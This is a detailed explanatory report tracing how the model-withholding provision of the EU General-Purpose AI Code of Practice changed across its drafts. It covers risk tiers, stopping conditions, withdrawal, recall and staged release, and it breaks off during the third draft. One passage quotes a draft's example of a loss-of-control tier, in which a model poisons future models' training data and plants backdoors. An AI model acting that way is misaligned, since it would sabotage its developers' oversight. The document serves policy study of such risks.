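# How the model-withholding provision changed across drafts of the EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice

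## The AI Act, the Code of Practice and what it means to withhold a model

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a document that companies can voluntarily sign to show how they meet the European Union's rules for general-purpose AI models, the large models behind products such as chatbots and coding assistants. Independent experts wrote the text, and it appeared on 10 July 2025, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). Much of it concerns documentation, copyright and testing. Its safety chapter also contains a withholding provision, which covers when a company should stop work on a model, keep it from the public, limit who may use it, or withdraw it after release. The provision went through three drafts before the final text, and its wording changed.

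The obligations behind the Code come from the AI Act, an EU regulation in force since 1 August 2024. Most of the Act concerns AI systems, meaning applications that people use, and sorts them by purpose. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an online overview, describes four risk levels, from banned practices such as social scoring to uses with minimal or no risk. General-purpose models have a separate chapter. A model is the trained component and a system is what someone builds around it, so one model can be part of many systems. This distinction makes it difficult to define a recall.

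### Which models, and what their providers owe

The safety rules apply only to "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". Under the EU AI Act's *Article 51*, a model belongs to this class if it has "high-impact capabilities", which evaluators establish with technical tools and benchmarks, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Commission can make that decision on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. The law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). This presumption is rebuttable, so a provider may argue from the model's actual capabilities that it poses no systemic risk, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). The Commission can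 change the threshold as the technology changes.

*Article 3* of the EU AI Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models, so the standard rises as the field advances. It defines systemic risk as a risk that is specific to these capabilities, has a significant impact on the EU market, and can spread at scale through the products built on the model. The impact can come from the number of people the model reaches or from its effects on health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) listed examples including offensive cyber capabilities, help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and loss of human control over autonomous models.

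A provider is the company or body that develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the market under its own name. Article 55 of the EU AI Act gives providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk four duties beyond those that apply to all general-purpose models. They must evaluate the model by state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave. They must "assess and mitigate" possible systemic risks at EU level from the model's development, placing on the market or use. They must track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises general-purpose models. They must also protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack.

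None of these duties refers to withholding a model, and whether the second implies it depends on how "mitigate" is interpreted. If a provider finds a grave risk that no available safeguard reduces, the only mitigation left is not to supply the model, so on a broad reading Article 55(1) already contains a duty to withhold. On a narrower reading, a provider that has tested the model and installed the best safeguards it could find has met its duty to mitigate and may supply the model. Article 55 also doesn't define the level at which a systemic risk becomes too great, so a usable rule on withholding had to be written elsewhere.

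### Why the detail went into a code

EU product law normally fills such gaps with harmonised standards. The legislature sets general requirements, European standards bodies work out the technical detail at the Commission's request, and a company that follows the standard is legally presumed to comply. *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*, Laura Caroli's analysis for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, explains why standards were not an option in this case. AI safety was a young field, only a handful of models reached the threshold, and few providers had established risk management practices that a standard could codify. The obligations were also due to apply twelve months after the Act entered into force, and standardisation takes much longer.

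The legislature therefore chose a code of practice as a stopgap. Under Article 56 of the EU AI Act, the AI Office encourages and facilitates the drafting, may invite all providers to take part, and may draw on support from civil society, academia and other experts. The code should cover at least the obligations in Article 55, including the "measures, procedures and modalities" for assessing and managing systemic risks. These must be proportionate to the risks and take account of their severity and probability. Providers can rely on the code to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard exists. A provider that does not adhere to the code must show the Commission some other adequate means of compliance.

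Like Article 55, Article 56 does not mention withholding a model. Its instruction to take "international approaches" into account was still important, because by the time drafting began, one such approach already included a promise not to release dangerous models.

### Who wrote the Code, and when

The AI Office opened a call for participants on 30 July 2024 and held the first plenary on 30 September, with nearly 1,000 people attending. According to Caroli, more than two-thirds were individual experts and academics, 4 percent were from model providers and 21 percent were from other industry. The plenary split into four working groups. The first dealt with transparency and copyright for all general-purpose models. The other three dealt only with models with systemic risk, and covered risk assessment, technical mitigation and governance inside the company, respectively.

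The participants commented on the drafts, but thirteen independent experts wrote them. The AI Office selected these five chairs and eight vice-chairs for their expertise and independence, and for a balance of gender and geography. In the Code's documents they are the Chairs and Vice-Chairs, or the Chairs for short. Matthias Samwald chaired the group on risk assessment, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio the one on technical mitigation, and Marietje Schaake the one on governance. The first draft placed the withholding provision under technical mitigation, the subject of Bengio's group, though the provision drew on risk assessments, which belonged to Samwald's.

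The Chairs also met providers in dedicated workshops during each round because providers were the Code's main addressees, according to the European Commission's page on the drafting process, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The first workshop took place on 23 October 2024, three weeks before any draft was public. Caroli expected the frankest exchanges to happen in these workshops, and access to the drafters later became a grievance. Representatives of the member states and members of the European Parliament also met the Chairs between drafts.

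The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) reports 427 written submissions to an opening consultation that closed in September 2024, 354 on the first draft and 336 on the second. These figures count submissions on any part of the Code, including copyright, so they don't measure how many people had a view on withholding.

The drafting moved quickly. The AI Office published the first draft on 14 November 2024 (European Commission, *Commission publishes first draft of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice*, 2024), and participants had two weeks to comment. The second draft followed on 19 December, three weeks after comments closed. The European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024) scheduled the third for the week of 17 February 2025. It came out on 11 March, but the European Commission's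 *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025) still gave May as the date for the final text.

Article 56 set 2 May 2025 as the deadline for the code. It also allowed the Commission to write common rules itself if no code was ready by 2 August 2025, when the obligations began to apply. The Chairs delivered the final text on 10 July, almost ten weeks after the first date and 23 days before the second.

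### The acts that count as withholding

"Withholding" here covers several decisions made at different points in a model's life. A provider can stop developing a model, which may mean halting a training run or declining to improve an existing model. It can finish the model but not release it. It can release it only to a restricted group, such as vetted security researchers, or with some functions switched off. After release, it can withdraw the model, so that no new users obtain it, or recall it, so that existing users lose it too. The first draft of the Code also included deletion.

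The AI Act defines "making available on the market" as supplying an AI system or a general-purpose AI model for distribution or use on the EU market in the course of a commercial activity, whether for payment or free of charge. "Placing on the market" means the first such supply. A provider therefore places a model on the market once but may make it available for years. A promise not to *place* a model on the market covers only its launch, while a promise not to *make it available* also covers continued supply.

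Both terms cover models as well as systems, but the Act defines withdrawal and recall only for systems. Article 3 defines "withdrawal of an AI system" as any step meant to "prevent an AI system in the supply chain being made available on the market". A "recall of an AI system" aims at "the return to the provider or taking out of service or disabling the use" of a system that deployers already have. A deployer is a person or body that uses a system for non-personal purposes. Amendments to the Act in 2026 left both definitions unchanged, although the Code is about models and commentators on the Act speak freely of model recalls.

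Replacing "system" with "model" in the definition of withdrawal loses very little. Recall is harder to adapt, because a model often reaches deployers through downstream providers, the companies that build it into their own products. A recall might then mean taking the model back from those companies or disabling every product they have built on it, and the definition does not make clear which. The ordinary meaning will probably be enough if people read the code in good faith, but in a dispute over whether a company had recalled its model, its lawyers would first point to the missing definition.

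How a model is released makes more practical difference than whether its removal is called withdrawal or recall. When a model runs only on the provider's own servers, the two can be nearly the same, since the provider can cut off new and existing customers alike. When a provider has published the model's weights, the numerical parameters needed to run it, it can take down the download page but cannot recall the copies on other people's machines. For an open-weight model, the decision before release is therefore close to the only one that counts. In their third draft, the Chairs acknowledged that providers have different tools for limiting risk where weights are freely available.

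Releasing a model to fewer users is a borderline case. A company that gives a powerful model to only fifty selected customers can describe this as partial withholding or as a safeguard that makes release acceptable. The final Code appears to treat limited release as both. According to *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), a summary on the website artificialintelligenceact.eu, the Code lists phased access among the ordinary safety measures and restrictions on use, alongside market withdrawal, among the responses to unacceptable risk.

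Keeping a model inside the company does not always keep it off the market in the legal sense. The European Commission's Q&A *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that a model also counts as placed on the market when its provider builds it into its own AI system and supplies that system or puts it into service. An exception for purely internal processes does not cover models with systemic risk. On this reading, a company could place such a model on the market without any outside customers, because "putting into service" includes a provider's own use of a system in the EU.

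Stopping development is the measure that fits the AI Act least well. Article 55 covers risks that stem from development, which suggests that a provider's duties begin before release. Yet the definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. The two provisions point to different answers on whether the Act applies before release, which is when a rule requiring companies to halt training would take effect.

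### The promise made at Seoul

The idea that a developer should set a limit in advance and withhold a model that crosses it did not originate in the EU. Its most prominent statement before the Code came from the AI summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024, where the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies had agreed to voluntary promises. The UK Government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists the companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, xAI, Zhipu.ai from China and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates.

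The UK Government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) describes a mechanism for withholding a model. Each company sets thresholds at which severe risks from a model, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable", and explains how it will keep risks below them. It develops or deploys a model further only if it judges that the risk remaining after safeguards is below the thresholds. In the extreme, the companies commit "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they cannot apply mitigations that keep the risks below the thresholds. Each company was to publish a safety framework with these details before the next summit, in France in early 2025.

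This promise was stronger than anything in Article 55, since it explicitly mentioned not proceeding and covered development as well as release. But each company was to define its own thresholds and judge whether a model had crossed them. Input from "trusted actors", including home governments, was required only "as appropriate". Companies could also change their approach as the science developed, provided they explained the change publicly. A company that set its thresholds high enough could keep the promise without ever withholding a model. The text did require that it be possible to assess whether a threshold had been breached, but outsiders would need access to the evidence to check.

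The Seoul text also contains no express promise to withdraw or recall a model already in use. Withdrawal and recall were already established in product-safety law, where they are routine for faulty products. The Code's provision combines these measures with the Seoul approach.

Bengio, not yet a chair of the Code, welcomed the companies' commitment to halt models that present extreme risks "until they can make them safe", and added that other regulatory measures would have to accompany the voluntary promise. Article 56 already directed the Code's drafters to international approaches, so the idea did not necessarily reach them through Bengio. The first draft's wording closely resembled the Seoul threshold. It asked companies to define at least one tier of severity at which risk "would be considered intolerable absent appropriate safeguards".

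## The first two drafts: describing when a model would not proceed (November and December 2024)

The first draft had a threshold for intolerable risk much like the one in the Seoul commitments, but it left out the companies' promise not to proceed if they could not keep risks below it. Instead, on 14 November 2024, the Chairs asked signatories (the providers that sign the Code) to describe in writing the conditions under which a model would not go ahead. In both this draft and the second, which followed on 19 December, the withholding provision alone does not establish whether signatories were also promising to obey those conditions. That depends largely on clauses elsewhere in the two texts.

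### Measure 14 of the first draft

The safety rules in the European Commission's first draft rely on two documents that each signatory writes. The Safety and Security Framework, or Framework, explains how the signatory assesses and limits systemic risk across all its models. The Safety and Security Report covers a single model and includes its test results and an assessment of its safeguards. In December the Chairs renamed this report the Model Report.

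Under Measure 14, signatories would "establish a process to decide whether to proceed or not" with developing and deploying a model with systemic risk. They would describe the process in the Framework and base it on the findings in the Model Report. The measure's stated purpose was to deal with "insufficient safety and security mitigations", so it was meant for cases where a company had tried to make a model safe but had not fully succeeded. Three sub-measures gave the details.

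Sub-Measure 14.1 would have required the Framework to give the conditions under which further development and deployment "will not proceed", and those under which an existing model "will be removed from deployment or deleted". The company would use the Model Report to judge whether those conditions were met after it had put its safeguards in place, so the test was the remaining risk rather than the model's raw capability. Deletion went further than anything the companies had accepted at Seoul. The Chairs did not explain why they included it, though a deleted model cannot be stolen or quietly put back into service.

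The sub-measure did not specify what the conditions had to be. Elsewhere, the draft required signatories to define a tier of intolerable risk and to plan safeguards "designed to keep systemic risks below an intolerable level", but Sub-Measure 14.1 referred to neither requirement. A company could therefore have complied with each clause while setting its stopping point at a different level from the risk its Framework defined as intolerable.

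Sub-Measure 14.2 dealt with how a company could go ahead after all. The Chairs gave two examples, "better safety and security mitigations" and "the presentation of a cost-benefit analysis". Better safeguards would reduce the risk, but a company could have used a cost-benefit analysis to justify releasing the same model with the same safeguards, even after meeting its own condition for stopping. The company would have done that analysis itself, while standing to earn money from the release.

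Counting benefits has some merit, because a model that finds software flaws helps defenders as well as attackers, and a rule that ignored the defenders could block a release that made people safer overall. The Chairs also wrote in an explanatory box that proportionality meant "taking into account both benefits and risks". As a check, they would have the company record the analysis in the Model Report, in enough detail for an outsider to assess the method. Someone would also review the analysis, with an external review at higher levels of severity. But the sub-measure set no limit on how large a risk the benefits could outweigh.

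Under Sub-Measure 14.3, Signatories would state when their decisions "will have input or require authorisation from external actors", including government bodies such as the AI Office. The Chairs wrote "when" and not "whether", which could suggest that they expected some decisions to need outside permission. Signatories would also send Model Reports to the AI Office "ahead of the decisions they pertain to", in particular before placing a new model on the market, and would ensure "sufficient independent expert testing before deployment". None of these clauses gave the AI Office a veto, but a company reading them together had some reason to see the beginnings of an approval procedure.

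Commentators at the time described Measure 14 in procedural terms. Caroli, writing for CSIS, said the draft included "the possibility of deciding to not proceed" with deployment under specific conditions. The law firm A&O Shearman, in *European Commission publishes first draft of GPAI code of practice*, described a requirement to develop procedures for deciding whether to proceed with developing a model. Neither described the measure as a ban on releasing models above a certain level of risk.

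The Chairs put boxes of open questions under many of the draft's measures, but none under Measure 14. Participants could still comment on it through the European Commission's survey, which listed Measure 14 and its three sub-measures separately. Respondents could rate each one on a four-step scale from "removed in its entirety" to "close to where it needs to be", with 500 characters to explain the rating and another 500 to suggest improvements. The responses were confidential. According to the Commission, participants also spoke at working-group meetings in the week of 18 November, and the minutes of the workshops with providers were to go to all plenary participants. The main public record of how this feedback affected the withholding provision is the set of notes that the Chairs printed in the second draft.

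### Commitment 13 of the second draft

The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) appeared five weeks after the first. The Chairs had renamed the levels, calling a general promise a "commitment" and the steps for carrying it out "measures". The old Measure 14 became Commitment 13, with four measures under it. The Chairs warned that none of the text was settled. They might still drop recent additions, and they might have left some passages unchanged only because they had not reached them yet.

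Commitment 13 opens with a reference to the AI Act that Measure 14 lacked. "In order to fulfil their obligations" under points (b) and (d) of Article 55(1), signatories commit to mitigating the risks that remain where safeguards are insufficient by establishing a process to decide "whether and how to proceed". The Chairs evidently took the broad view of the duty to mitigate in Article 55, since their text treats the decision whether to proceed as a way of mitigating risk. The Framework would also have to show how such decisions move up through the company to its management body.

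Measure 13.1 has signatories detail the conditions under which development and deployment will not proceed, and this time the Chairs specified what triggers a stop. The first trigger is that safeguards are insufficient for "keeping risk below an unacceptable level", and the second is that they are insufficient for "appropriately mitigating risk that is below an unacceptable level". Suppose a company regards risk as unacceptable when a model can attack a power grid without human help. A model with that ability and weak safeguards meets the first trigger. A weaker model that helps ordinary criminals break into small businesses does not, but it meets the second if the company has made no reasonable effort to prevent that use.

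The second trigger has no counterpart in the Seoul promise. It could make the provision much wider, since almost any powerful model carries some risk below the unacceptable level, but its reach depends on the word "appropriately", which the measure does not define. A company could usually add a safeguard and proceed, so the trigger would lead to improved releases more often than it would prevent them.

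For models already in use, the Framework would describe a process for "de-deploying" a model, unless the company had released it openly, and for switching to another model in its place. The AI Act uses the terms "withdrawal" and "recall" instead. Many businesses build products on a model that runs on the provider's servers, and switching it off would break those products unless another model replaced it. A provider with an older model available as a replacement can remove a dangerous one with much less disruption, and so has less reason to hesitate. Signatories would also reassess a deployed model at least every six months, which would supply some of the evidence for such a decision.

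The second draft no longer mentioned deletion. Less visibly, it also dropped the requirement to state conditions for removing an existing model from use, which the first draft had asked for alongside conditions for stopping a new one. In Measure 13.1 the conditions apply to "further development and deployment", while de-deployment needs only a process, to be used "if needed". The separate sentence about de-deployment suggests that the Chairs did not mean the conditions to cover existing models, although continuing to serve customers could arguably count as further deployment.

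Measure 13.2, which covers the decision to resume after a stop, is stricter than the earlier text. The company must put appropriate safeguards in place and then carry out any risk assessments needed to show that the risk is now below the unacceptable level and that the company has dealt properly with lower risks too. It can no longer restart a halted model by arguing that the benefits outweigh the danger. Benefits remain relevant in Measure 5.3, where the Chairs encourage signatories to consider them when justifying a deployment in the Model Report.

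Measure 13.3 was new. Signatories would say "whether and how" they release models in stages to keep risk down. The Chairs listed six practices that this might include, among them:

- limiting access to vetted users at first and widening it as risk assessments allow;
- starting with a closed release before any open one;
- setting criteria in advance for moving from one stage to the next;
- keeping the ability to restrict access again.

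Staged release lets a company withhold a model partially. A company that would resist cancelling a finished model may well accept releasing it to fifty customers for a few months, while it learns how people use the model and can still turn back. But a model that would fail the test for general release may also reach selected customers in what the company calls a first stage, and a few customers can be enough for some kinds of harm. The measure would not have prevented either outcome. Because it used the word "whether", a Framework stating that the company does not stage its releases would also have complied.

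In Measure 13.4, the Chairs rewrote the clause on outside input. Signatories would disclose "if and when" external actors have a say in development and deployment decisions, particularly where unacceptable risks are involved. The Chairs added that the measure "does not require such involvement or authorisation" but does require transparency about "its presence or absence". A company could therefore have met the measure in full by stating that no outside actor influences these decisions. The Chairs also cited the matching paragraph of the Seoul commitments and no longer named the AI Office, referring only to "relevant government actors".

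### The reasons the Chairs gave

A note under Commitment 13 lists two major changes made "in response to feedback". The Chairs gave more detail and examples of what a description of the decision process should include, with staged release as the main addition. They also clarified that the commitment did not require outside input into decisions.

The Chairs did not say who had asked for either change, but their notes on neighbouring commitments suggest who may have asked for the second. Under Measure 16.1, they wrote that providers feared external assessment before release could lead to a "de facto pre-approval regime". Under Measure 19.4, they reported a similar worry about having to submit the Model Report before deployment. They responded by making the report due by the time a company places the model on the market, and only encouraging companies to send it two weeks earlier. The second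 change, which rewrote the clause on outside input, fits this pattern. The same companies had probably objected to the word "authorisation" in the first draft.

The note also describes Measure 13.4 slightly wrongly. According to the note, signatories need to describe outside input only if such input is required, but the measure also requires them to disclose its absence. The difference is small, but without this disclosure the AI Office and the public could not be sure that no outsider is involved.

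The omissions from the note are more serious. The Chairs did not mention that they had removed the cost-benefit route, dropped deletion, added two triggers for stopping, or exempted openly released models from de-deployment. Some of these changes loosened the provision and others tightened it, and the note left out the most important tightening. Most of the omitted changes affect a company's freedom to release a model more than the two changes the note reports. Haste may explain the omissions, since the Chairs had five weeks between drafts and said that they had concentrated on clarifications and essential details.

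### Models released openly

The clause on removal in the European Commission's first draft made no exception for open-weight models. This was a mistake, or at least a gap, because a company with such a model could have set conditions for removing it without having any means to do so. The Chairs knew that open release needed separate treatment. They excused published weights from the draft's security measures, because weights that anyone can download don't need protection from theft. They also asked how providers could monitor such models after release and which responses to serious incidents would suit them, but did not yet have answers.

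The bracketed phrase "where not openly released" in Measure 13.1 exempted openly released models from the second draft's requirement to have a process for removal. This is reasonable for copies that a company can no longer recall, but the exemption covers the whole model, including copies the company still controls. Some companies publish a model's weights and also run the model on their own servers for paying customers. They could switch off that service at any time, but the measure would not require them to have a process for doing so. The measure also does not mention smaller steps that remain possible after an open release, such as taking down the official download page. The requirement in Measure 4.5 to define corrective measures for serious incidents in advance has no such exemption and would have filled some of this gap.

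The exception does not extend to the decision before release. Under the first sentence of Measure 13.1, the conditions for not proceeding apply to open and closed models alike. Commitment 13 has no stricter test for open releases, even though they cannot be undone. The draft addresses this indirectly by having signatories consider, when analysing risks, how they plan to distribute a model and how easily users could remove its guardrails. Both should count against publishing the weights of a dangerous model. The suggested closed release before an open one would give a company a trial period in which it could still change its mind.

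After an open release, the Chairs relied on monitoring. The European Commission's second draft encourages all signatories to consider methods such as rewarding people who report flaws, searching for the model in software repositories and known malware, and watching public forums for new patterns of use. Once a company retires a model, it may stop assessing and mitigating the model's risks, but providers of open-source models commit to continue monitoring with appropriate methods. Monitoring could not bring back an open model, but a company that learns how people misused one has better evidence for deciding whether to withhold the next.

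### Who decides what is unacceptable

Commitment 13 depends on what counts as an "unacceptable level" of risk, which signatories set under Measure 4.2. For each systemic risk it identifies, a signatory describes and justifies a series of risk tiers. It may define them by model capabilities, harmful scenarios, expected harm, scale of use, or some combination of these. At least one tier must mark the level at which the signatory would consider the risk unacceptable, and the signatory must justify that choice.

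The company would set the level, but it would have to choose its tiers in line with best practice and international approaches, and follow any guidance from the AI Office, which could extend to the "unacceptable level of risk" itself. The AI Office could therefore have influenced the level directly by publishing guidance, without any change to the Code. Until it did, the decision would have stayed with each company. The Chairs also wanted tiers on "a fixed and comparable scale across Signatories", where possible. On such a scale, an outsider could easily see if one company tolerated more risk than its competitors.

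The draft included preliminary performance indicators to show whether a signatory was meeting its commitments. The indicator for Measure 4.2 was the percentage of identified risks for which a signatory had defined an unacceptable tier and explained its choice, with a target of 100 percent. A signatory could meet that target by setting tiers so high that no model would ever reach them. Commitment 13 had no indicator, though the Chairs said that missing indicators reflected a lack of time, not a final decision.

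The Chairs would have had difficulty setting the levels themselves. As Caroli pointed out for CSIS, the levels of risk considered intolerable in industries such as aviation and energy are known, measurable and widely accepted, while researchers are still studying frontier AI as it develops. In the first draft, the Chairs asked participants whether a standard or a consensus on tiers was forming. In the second, they set out a procedure for each company to choose and defend its own tiers, rather than proposing common ones.

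A model may reach the "unacceptable tier" and still go on sale. Measure 4.2 describes this tier as a level of risk that would be unacceptable "potentially in the absence of appropriate safety and security mitigations". For example, a company might set its unacceptable tier for biological weapons at a model that can guide a non-specialist through making a dangerous pathogen, and then develop a model that can do this. The company filters the model's answers, limits access to certain functions, tests the result and concludes that the remaining risk is acceptable. The model can proceed if the company justifies in its Framework, as Measure 4.3 requires, why it expects the safeguards to achieve this, with a margin of safety.

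When a model reaches the tier, the company therefore withholds it only if the company itself decides that its safeguards are inadequate. The company has also defined the tier, chosen most of the tests and judged the results. It has less discretion in one case. Measure 4.3 also has signatories state, where appropriate, that safeguards for a given tier do not yet exist. If a company has said this in its Framework and then finds that its model has reached that tier, it cannot cite safeguards as a reason to proceed.

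### A promise to stop or a promise to write

The wording of Measure 13.1 favours the weaker reading. Signatories "commit to detailing in their Framework conditions" under which a model will not proceed, so a company that published a careful list of conditions and then ignored it would still have complied with the wording of this measure. The first draft's Sub-Measure 14.1 has the same structure. The Chairs did write a direct duty in Commitment 12, on security, where signatories commit to implementing protections against a specified class of attackers. The Seoul text contained a direct promise on withholding that the Chairs could have copied, but they did not use it. Their note describes the changes to Commitment 13 as changes to what "a description of a decision process" should include.

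But under Commitment 4, signatories also commit to "adopting, implementing, and making available" a Framework, which details the policies that the signatory "adheres to". The first draft had nearly the same words in its Measure 7. If a company writes in its Framework that it will not deploy a model under certain conditions, and then deploys one under those conditions, it has met its duty under Measure 13.1 to write the conditions down. But it has broken Commitment 4, because it is not implementing its Framework.

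Commitment 15 supports this reading. Six months after placing a model on the market, Signatories would assess whether they had followed their Framework for that model and report the result to their management body. The first draft had asked for the same kind of assessment annually. These assessments are a weak safeguard, since a company's own staff may carry them out and the model has been in use for half a year by then. They are better as evidence that the Framework was meant to be more than a description, since there would otherwise be no reason to check adherence to it.

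Under Commitment 11, signatories also commit to safety mitigations that are proportional to the risks, and to "reducing risks to acceptable levels". A company that deploys a model whose risks it cannot reduce to an acceptable level therefore appears to have broken this commitment, regardless of what its Framework says. The corresponding passage in the first draft called only for a plan designed to keep risks below an intolerable level.

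Commitment 13 exists for cases in which safeguards are insufficient, so the Chairs must have thought that a company could fall short under Commitment 11 and still have a decision to make. That decision is narrow, because after a stop, Measure 13.2 lets a model proceed only once the company has shown that the risk is below the unacceptable level. Signatories also agree to interpret all commitments "as intended to ensure the most effective assessment and mitigation of systemic risks", which is hard to reconcile with a reading that lets a company ignore its own stopping conditions.

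The second draft is therefore better read as containing a duty to stop, at a point the company chose and described in its own words. The argument is weaker for the first draft, which did not specify what the conditions had to contain and allowed a cost-benefit analysis to override them. If companies had signed the second draft as it stood, they could still have easily softened the duty. For example, a Framework might say that the company will halt a model "if the board concludes that the remaining risk is unacceptable", which is worded as a condition but leaves every case to the board. Measure 13.1 also "does not preclude the use of other conditions or processes" in making decisions. The Chairs presumably meant that companies could have further reasons for stopping, but a company might read this as permission to weigh further reasons for going ahead.

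A company approaching its own limit could also raise that limit in its Framework and then comply with the new version. The draft discourages this but does not forbid it. Signatories commit to making their Framework more effective over time, and they must justify their tiers and give the AI Office any updated version within five business days of confirming it. The AI Office would therefore see a loosened limit soon after the change, but Commitment 13 does not give it the power to object.

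The December draft would have made it harder for the AI Office to see whether a company had followed the Framework in a particular decision. The first draft required signatories to write a report on every model with systemic risk that they developed, send it to the AI Office before the decision, and use the same document internally. In December the Chairs dropped all three requirements and required reports only for models that reached the EU market, and only once they did. They dropped the rule about identical documents because some respondents found it onerous and warned that it could lead legal departments to demand strict approval before staff researched systemic risks. Measure 5.3 instead asked for a "clear chain of reasoning" from the evidence to the decision to deploy.

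If a company had decided to withhold a model from the market, there would therefore have been no Model Report. If it had decided to release a model against its own conditions, the AI Office could not have counted on learning of that decision before the day of release. The AI Office could request other records under Commitment 20, but it would first have needed to know there was something to ask about. Measure 19.1 allowed a company not to notify the AI Office of a model if the company had strong reason to believe it would never place that model on the EU market.

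## The third draft: comparing risk with criteria set in advance (March 2025)

In the third draft, of 11 March 2025, the Chairs dropped Commitment 13, the separate commitment on development and deployment decisions. They moved most of it into a new Commitment II.5, "Systemic risk acceptance determination", and the rest into the rules on the Framework. In the second draft, Commitment 9 had covered comparing a model's risks with the company's risk tiers, and Commitment 13 had covered deciding whether to proceed, with the commitments on evidence and safeguards in between. In the third draft, the decision directly followed the comparison. The European Commission gave participants until 30 March to comment.

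The merger changed what signatories would promise, although the Chairs presented it as streamlining. Under the December draft, signatories would mainly have described in their Frameworks when they would stop, while the March draft would also have required them to act in certain ways once they found a risk unacceptable. Commitment II.5 itself is more cautious, since signatories use the comparison "to inform the decision of whether or not to proceed". Whether a company could find a risk unacceptable and release the model anyway depends on how that phrase fits with the measures under the commitment.

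### Setting the criteria

Measure II.1.2 has each signatory write "systemic risk acceptance criteria" into its Framework. These are the conditions under which an organisation accepts a risk, and other industries often state them as numbers. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) gives the example of American aviation, where the probability of a failure that prevents safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight hour. AI companies mostly use capability thresholds instead, because testing what a model can do is easier than estimating the harm it will cause. Capability is an imperfect proxy for risk, since harm also depends on how many people want to misuse the model and how well society has prepared.

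The Chairs let companies choose between these approaches. Under the European Commission's third draft, a signatory could define its risk tiers by a model's capabilities, its propensities (how it tends to behave), harmful outcomes or scenarios, expected harm, or numerical estimates of risk. The tiers had to be measurable, and at least one had to mark unacceptable risk. In December the Chairs had required tiers for every identified risk, but they now required them for only four types: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. For other risks, a company still needed acceptance criteria but could express them in another form.

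The draft gives two examples of the format, though the Chairs did not endorse their content. In one, a model reaches the unacceptable tier for cyber offence when it can fully automate attacks at the scale of a well-resourced state organisation, at no more than the cost of human experts. Before its model reaches that tier, the company needs SL4 security, a level on a scale from the research organisation RAND that, according to the example, no security yet meets. In the other, a model reaches the unacceptable tier for loss of control when it sabotages future models by poisoning their training data and planting backdoors in the code that runs them. Here the safeguards are meant to keep the model from reaching the tier, so a company whose model reached it anyway could hardly cite them as a reason to release it.

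Each company would set its own tiers, as in the December draft, and justify them by explaining how each one relates to a harmful outcome. The Chairs removed the request for a "fixed and comparable scale across Signatories" because it contradicted the freedom to define tiers differently. Their reason was reasonable, since a tier based on test scores and one based on expected deaths don't fit on one scale, but the change took away an easy way for outsiders to compare companies.

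The AI Office's influence over the tiers also became less certain. The December draft had companies follow the Office's guidance, but the third draft required them to align their criteria with best practices endorsed by recognised international bodies or expert groups, "or AI Office guidance where available". A company could read that "or" as a choice and follow an expert group whose limits it preferred. The preamble counts against this reading, because signatories recognise in it that the Code is to be interpreted in accordance with AI Office guidance. Even so, the Chairs had removed the clause that most plainly allowed the AI Office to set the level.

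Under Measure II.4.12, signatories would also have had to leave a safety margin to account for past underestimates of models' abilities, general uncertainty in the results, and improvements to the model after release. Suppose a company sets its unacceptable tier at 80 percent success on a set of hacking tasks, and its new model succeeds at 72 percent. If users of earlier models typically achieved success rates ten percentage points higher than tests had shown, the company should treat the new model as having reached the tier. A company that needed an external assessor but could not find a qualified one would have had to consider the added uncertainty when judging whether the risk was acceptable.

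The draft did not state how to combine the results for different risks. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) identifies the same gap in companies' own frameworks, where it is unclear whether one unacceptable risk should make a model's overall risk unacceptable. For the third draft, the better answer is that one is enough, because signatories would have set criteria for each risk separately, and being harmless in biology does not make a model less dangerous as a hacking tool. It is harder to judge a model with several risks that each fall just below their limits. Signatories would also have described how they identify unacceptable risk "independently" of the tiers, and a company could have used that description to cover such a case, but the draft did not require it to.

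### What a company must do when the risk is unacceptable

Measure II.5.2 has the heading "Not proceeding where systemic risk is deemed unacceptable". A signatory in this position "shall take appropriate steps to bring such risk to an acceptable level", in accordance with its Framework. The steps depend on whether the model is already on the market:

- If it is not, the company can, for example, add safeguards until the risk is acceptable, or not make the model available.
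- If it is, the company must "restrict the making available, withdraw, or recall" the model, or "otherwise address the systemic risks".

In both cases the company must at least follow the relevant steps in its Framework. It must then reanalyse the risk and compare it with the criteria again before proceeding.

The measure therefore mentions restricting, withdrawing, recalling and not releasing a model, but always alongside some alternative. The AI Act's terms "withdrawal" and "recall" replaced the second draft's "de-deploying". Because the draft's glossary gives priority to the Act's definitions, the Chairs also brought into the Code the Act's uncertainty about what it means to recall a model.

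For unreleased models, a company would struggle to meet the requirement by any step other than withholding the model, although the words "for example" seem to allow others. Any step it takes has to bring the risk to an acceptable level. If no safeguard does this, the company's only option is not to release the model.

The alternative for released models, "otherwise address the systemic risks", is much wider. A company could keep selling a dangerous model while it worked on a fix, and the measure sets no deadline. But the measure ends by requiring the company to repeat its assessment before proceeding with "ongoing making available", which suggests that it should stop supplying the model in the meantime. The Chairs did not reconcile this requirement with the wider alternative.

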